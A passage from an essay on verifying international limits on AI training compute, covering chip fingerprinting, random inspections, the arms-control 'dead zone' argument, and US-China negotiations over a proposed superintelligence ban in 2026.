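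Inspectors would also have to find out what the registered chips were doing. In a method proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in 2023, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer keeps copies of the model from different stages of training and the data used between them. An inspector picks a stage at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy and the fingerprints. If the developer had secretly used the chips for something else, their fingerprints would not match any declared training run.

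Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a state had diverted 1 per cent of its declared chips to a secret project, a random check of 300 would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Random checks can only cover chips that inspectors know about. A state that kept a data centre off the register could pass every check, which is why tracking chips from the factory matters.

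Repeating a training run would expose the developer's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. The two sides could build a sealed computer together, keep it in the host country, and let it report only whether the records matched. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on similar devices to confirm that a container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer, and a state that can find unknown flaws in software would be better able to tamper with it.

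Much of the equipment for verifying possible agreements still needs work before rivals could rely on it. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a RAND strategy paper recommends that the United States develop this equipment now and get a clearer view of computing power at home and abroad, without assuming that any agreement will follow. That seems sensible, because engineers need years to design and test such devices, and a government that suddenly wanted a treaty might have only months.

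### The "dead zone" for arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about controlling AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and both are spread across the whole economy. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but it is confined to a small part of the economy and requires distinctive facilities. A state could easily disguise military AI as a commercial product. Inspectors could detect this only through intrusive access, which might reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

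Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise rather than limiting AI in general. They compare AI to the internal combustion engine, which changed many weapons without being a weapon itself. Military systems might have to use different hardware, carry watermarks that others could verify or follow particular safety protocols. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set the standards. To encourage companies to join, governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the costs and shut others out of valuable markets.

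The United States and the Soviet Union tried something like this in the SALT II agreement of 1979, which required bombers that carried cruise missiles to look different from those that did not, so that each side could count them by satellite. The United States added curved fairings to the wings of some of its B-52s to comply. The Senate never ratified the agreement, but both countries broadly observed its limits for several years.

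Visible markers could reduce some dangers, such as an air force mistaking a delivery drone for an attack drone. They would do less to ease the fear behind MAIM and preventive attack, which is that a rival will automate AI research and gain an overwhelming lead. A company can do that with civilian software, so nobody would have to mark the software as military until the lead existed. A state could also leave the marker off a secret system more easily than it could hide the shape of a bomber's wing.

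A limit on training compute avoids part of the dead-zone argument because it does not depend on a system's purpose. If a treaty forbids all runs above a certain size, inspectors do not have to decide whether a model is for logistics or for war. The parties also do not have to agree on what AGI is, only that large runs are dangerous enough to stop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works similarly. It never defines a nuclear weapon, and its inspectors track uranium and plutonium.

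This reply addresses the problem of definition better than that of access. Counting chips and operations reveals less than reading a laboratory's code, but inspectors would still have to enter commercial and perhaps military data centres. The comparison with plutonium is also imperfect, because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little, while the number of operations needed for a given AI system keeps falling. A limit that ignores purpose also forbids useful civilian models along with dangerous ones. In its draft, MIRI openly accepts costs to industry and financial markets, the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and the loss of the American lead in AI.

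### The United States and China

Any such treaty would need both the United States and China, which have so far agreed on little that limits AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment did not require a definition of AGI or provide for inspections.

AI was a major subject in Washington when Xi made a state visit in September 2026, the same week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a much smaller step, an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders and Casar had already promised in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that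 their bill would direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Critics of the bill, including some in the technology industry, thought the United States should not pause until other countries agreed to do the same. Casar answered that no other industry sets its own limits through voluntary commitments. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry that China would carry on during an American pause. If chips are as easy to track as supporters of compute limits believe, Washington could at least offer to open its data centres to inspection if China did the same.

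Trump publicly opposed anything of the kind. At the United Nations that week he repeated his rejection of a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. A president who believes this has little reason to accept an equal limit on both countries, even one that was easy to verify. Chinese leaders who believed the same would have more reason to want a limit, but they would also have to consider whether Washington would keep to one that made it lose its lead.
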